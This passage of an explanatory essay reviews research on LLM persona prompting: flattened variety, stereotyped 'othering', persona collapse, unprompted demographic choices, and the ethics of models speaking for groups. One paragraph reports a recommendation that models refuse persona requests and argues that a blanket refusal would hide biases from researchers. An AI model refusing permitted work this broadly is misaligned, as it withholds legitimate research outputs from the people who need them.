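The second fault that Wang and colleagues describe is *flattening*, or making a group look more uniform than it is. All four models gave less varied answers than the group's own members on nearly every measure. The researchers also sorted the answers to each question into five categories, based for example on how hard life sounded. In 100 tries, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three of the five.

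The models' non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used the same ones. In contrast, one real participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model scores best on that objective by matching how often people give each answer, not by always choosing the most common one. Post-training also seems to make flattening much worse. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) measured how much variety models lost as persona descriptions became more complex. The loss was roughly 35 percent in the base version of Qwen-72B and 59 percent in the version trained to follow instructions.

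Wang and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Names.** Replacing "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" usually brought the answers of Black personas closer to those of real Black participants, which fits the finding by Lutz and colleagues that names reduce stereotyped wording. It did less for white personas, and no name tells a model that someone is blind.
- **Higher temperature.** Raising GPT-4's temperature made its answers more varied, but they turned into nonsense before they matched the range of meaning in people's answers.
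- **Other attributes.** If the aim is only to collect a wide range of ideas, a persona doesn't need a race or gender. Personality types, political leanings and even star signs produced at least as much variety. For most models, short random profiles ("i have a cat named george") worked best.

The last result matters because demographic prompts can also *essentialize* a group, presenting its differences as fixed and natural. GPT-4 opened some answers as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" and some as a white man with "Hey buddy", which doesn't help a company brainstorm uses for an app.

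### Generated personas beside real self-descriptions

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. They asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, their average day, their values and their ambitions. The models answered the same questions while playing personas matched to those people. The prompts ranged from the person's race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 personas.

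The table gives some of the words that distinguished each group from white personas or white participants.

| Group | In the models' texts | In people's own texts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | community, resilience, justice, jazz | skills, analytical, career, friends |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, wisdom, land | learn, helping, business, festival |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | learning, math, anime, games |
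| Hispanic or Latino | abuela, roots, heritage, salsa | technical, science, god, learning |

Each of these groups had only 21 to 28 people, so a few participants could put a word on the list. People also sometimes fit a stereotype, as "math" and "anime" show. But hardly any participants referred to ancestral wisdom when describing an ordinary day.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the pattern *algorithmic othering*, in which a persona's minority identity is prominent but little about the individual comes through. The models' tone was also more flattering than the participants'. Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48 on one sentiment program's scale from −1 to 1.

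The comparison is slightly biased against the models, because every prompt stated the persona's race, while people taking the survey were only asked, in its introduction, how they express their identities. Someone asked about an average day has no reason to mention being Asian. But the models repeatedly mentioned race even when the prompt also gave an occupation and a relationship status, so the prompt's emphasis on race doesn't fully explain the result.

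When the prompt gave only race, minority personas also varied less than White ones. White personas scored 1.68 for diversity and Asian personas 1.11, while all five groups of real people scored between 1.86 and 1.97. These scores are higher than the paper's formula can produce for groups of this size, so the researchers probably rescaled them. The comparison between groups should still hold.

People have to judge whether a description is believable, because word counts and diversity scores don't measure that. *The Impostor is Among Us* (Lazik, Katins and colleagues, 2025) had 54 lay readers rate ten personas written by GPT-4o and ten written by researchers who study how people use computers. The readers found GPT-4o's personas more stereotypical and more positive, but just as believable. The prompt hadn't assigned any group, and GPT-4o gave all ten personas white-collar jobs and several of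 them matching hobbies.

A persona's believability may be weak evidence of its accuracy. *CoMPosT* cites psychological research showing that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little experience of. Members of the portrayed group are therefore the most useful readers, but Lazik and colleagues didn't match readers to personas in this way. A panel should also include several members of the group who are likely to disagree with each other, since one Hispanic reader, for example, can't speak for all Hispanic people.

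### Identities that nobody assigned

Models also add identities on their own. In *The Personality Trap*, five models turned 826 completed personality questionnaires into personas and had to choose each persona's demographics. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each made 99 percent of their personas white. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were the most varied, with 62 percent white and 35 percent Asian. No model produced a Muslim or Jewish persona. The personas were about 30 years old on average and usually lived in big American cities.

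GPT-4o generated the questionnaire answers while simulating a population of students, 79 percent of them women. When GPT-4o then created personas from those answers, only 26 percent were women. Because the answers didn't come from real people, the experiment shows which genders the models assign to a given personality, but can't show how accurate those assignments are.

The researchers then changed the answers to give every persona the highest score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of LGBTQ+ personas rose from 30 to 94 percent in GPT-4o and from 3 to 99 percent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but stayed at 3 percent or below in the other three models. *The Personality Trap* reports no research linking high psychoticism to being LGBTQ+ and warns that the models may be treating these identities as disorders.

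The models may have been portraying unconventional people rather than dangerous ones. The same scale includes a preference for going one's own way over following rules, and the altered personas also became more progressive and more often had creative jobs. Even so, a company that generated customers this way would get a group of rule-breakers who were nearly all LGBTQ+.

A persona can also bring out stereotypes about other people. Liu and colleagues had four Chinese models talk about 240 social groups, sometimes with instructions to say something bad or toxic. The overall level of hostility means little because some prompts asked for it, but text about groups defined by sexual orientation or physical appearance was often the most hostile, and text about groups defined by education or economic status was generally less so. The models also declined some requests more often when playing women,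 which the researchers think may reflect an association between women and caution or empathy. The tool used to measure hostility was developed for English, so it may have missed some Chinese insults and misread others.

### Persona collapse

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often give similar answers for very different personas, even when the personas are much more detailed than a single line. The researchers call this *persona collapse*. They used 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes ranging from age and politics to hobbies. Eight models answered a 44-item personality test, judged 131 moral scenarios and wrote self-introductions as each persona.

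They compared the personality results with those of 2,058 real Americans, treating each set of answers as a point in space. They used three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby. "Nearby" means within the distance to one of that person's closest human neighbours.
- **Uniformity** shows whether the points are spread out or clumped. A value of 0.5 is what random scatter would give, and values near 1 mean tight clusters.
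- **Complexity** estimates how many independent ways people differ from those around them.

| Respondents | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

A single score could be misleading. The personas of MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, look the most varied when measured by complexity, but they were very unlike real people. CoSER-Llama-8B, another role-play model, chose the middle option 84 percent of the time on the personality test but used a wider range of answers than any other model on the moral scenarios. Testing a simulated population on one task therefore can't establish that it is suitable for another.

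Llama 3.1 8B had a coverage of 0.47, and the extra training on characters that turned it into CoSER-Llama-8B made the lack of variety worse. Adding personas barely helped, so a billion descriptions like those in Persona Hub wouldn't give these models the missing variety.

On average, 89 percent of the self-introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86 percent its country, but only 30 percent mentioned age and 23 percent social class. A simulated town could therefore look diverse by gender and nationality even though few of its residents mentioned class.

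Xiao and colleagues also found that models that closely followed their personas exaggerated them. In Qwen3-32B, personas assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by 13.7 standard deviations, and they note that psychologists call a gap of 2 "huge". That benchmark is too strict, because it comes from comparing groups such as men and women, not people chosen for having a lot or a little of the trait. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of a population differ by about 4 standard deviations, which is still far less than 13.7.

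Most of the models were small, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so frontier models may keep more of a persona's details.

### Speaking for others

Besides distortion, which is a technical fault, Wang and colleagues object to a model speaking in place of the people it portrays. People with power have often spoken for those without it, sometimes with good intentions. Relatives and carers of autistic people have advocated medical treatment, while autistic people themselves wanted accommodations and less stigma. Researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of asking blind people, who move through the world quite differently, and prompting a model to answer as a blind person is a cheaper form of the same practice.

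Groups portrayed through persona prompts haven't consented to the portrayal. A person who sits for a paid interview can agree to become a digital twin, but nobody can agree on behalf of all Black women, and the people whose writing trained the model weren't asked. A company can therefore present a character as a member of a group without employing, paying or consulting anyone in that group. For example, Meta could present its AI character "Liv" as a Black queer mother whether or not any Black queer mother had a say in the character.

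Novelists write about people unlike themselves without asking permission, so consent can't be required for every portrayal. Synthetic respondents differ from novels mostly in how people use them. Readers know that a novel is one author's invention, and it doesn't take anyone's place in a survey. An organisation may report a synthetic respondent's answer as what Hispanic women think, and then see no need to ask them.

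Wang and colleagues accept some uses of persona prompting. They object most to questions such as "What is it like to be a woman?", where the answer gets its authority from the speaker's own life. They are less concerned about brainstorming and about labelling offensive messages, where their results showed little distortion. They also accept that a simulation may be justified when it supplements human participants, when a study would otherwise cost too much, or when the material would distress participants.

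Rehearsal is one of the easier uses to defend, because a trainee counsellor can practise on a simulated patient and make mistakes without hurting anyone. Xiao and colleagues cite a tool by Louie and others in which experts in the field set the principles the patient follows. The simulated patient has to be plausible but need not be statistically typical. But if every simulated Black patient is resilient, the trainee may learn to overlook a real Black patient who isn't coping.

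Using simulated users to test products for people whom designers usually overlook is harder to judge. Lazik and colleagues note that autistic people and others with special needs are often missing from design personas because designers struggle to reach them. A simulated user might reveal early that a form has no option for someone who can't use a phone. But a model is likely to misportray these users, and a team that has tested with simulated blind users may believe it has done enough. Designers have already worked with people who have Parkinson's disease, dementia or aphasia to create personas. A model could help develop such personas further without deciding what those people need.

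Studies can expose bias in personas only if models produce it. *Marked Personas* found the word "petite" in models' responses by asking them to describe themselves as an Asian woman. It also recommends that models consider refusing such requests, because they may be impossible to fulfil without stereotypes. A blanket refusal would hide a model's associations from researchers, but they could still affect a story or a job advert.

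### What better models would fix

The objections about misportrayal, caricature and flattening would be much weaker if a model's blind personas sounded like blind people and disagreed with one another as much as blind people do. Wang and colleagues doubt that newer models will achieve this while developers train them on the same kind of text in the same way. Training data that linked more writing to its authors' identities could help, but collecting it would raise privacy problems.

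Even an accurate portrayal of a group would not secure its members' consent, pay them or let them take part. Their views may also change, and a model can only estimate the new views until someone asks them again. Checking the model's accuracy would also require asking them.

Better simulation could even make it more tempting to exclude the people being simulated. Wang and colleagues quote Geddes's warning that letting people choose for themselves will seem expensive once their choices can be predicted cheaply. A city council that can simulate blind residents' views on a new crossing for a few dollars has less reason to pay for a meeting with them, especially if the simulation is accurate. But at a meeting, the residents could also reject the crossing or ask why the council hadn't consulted them before designing it.
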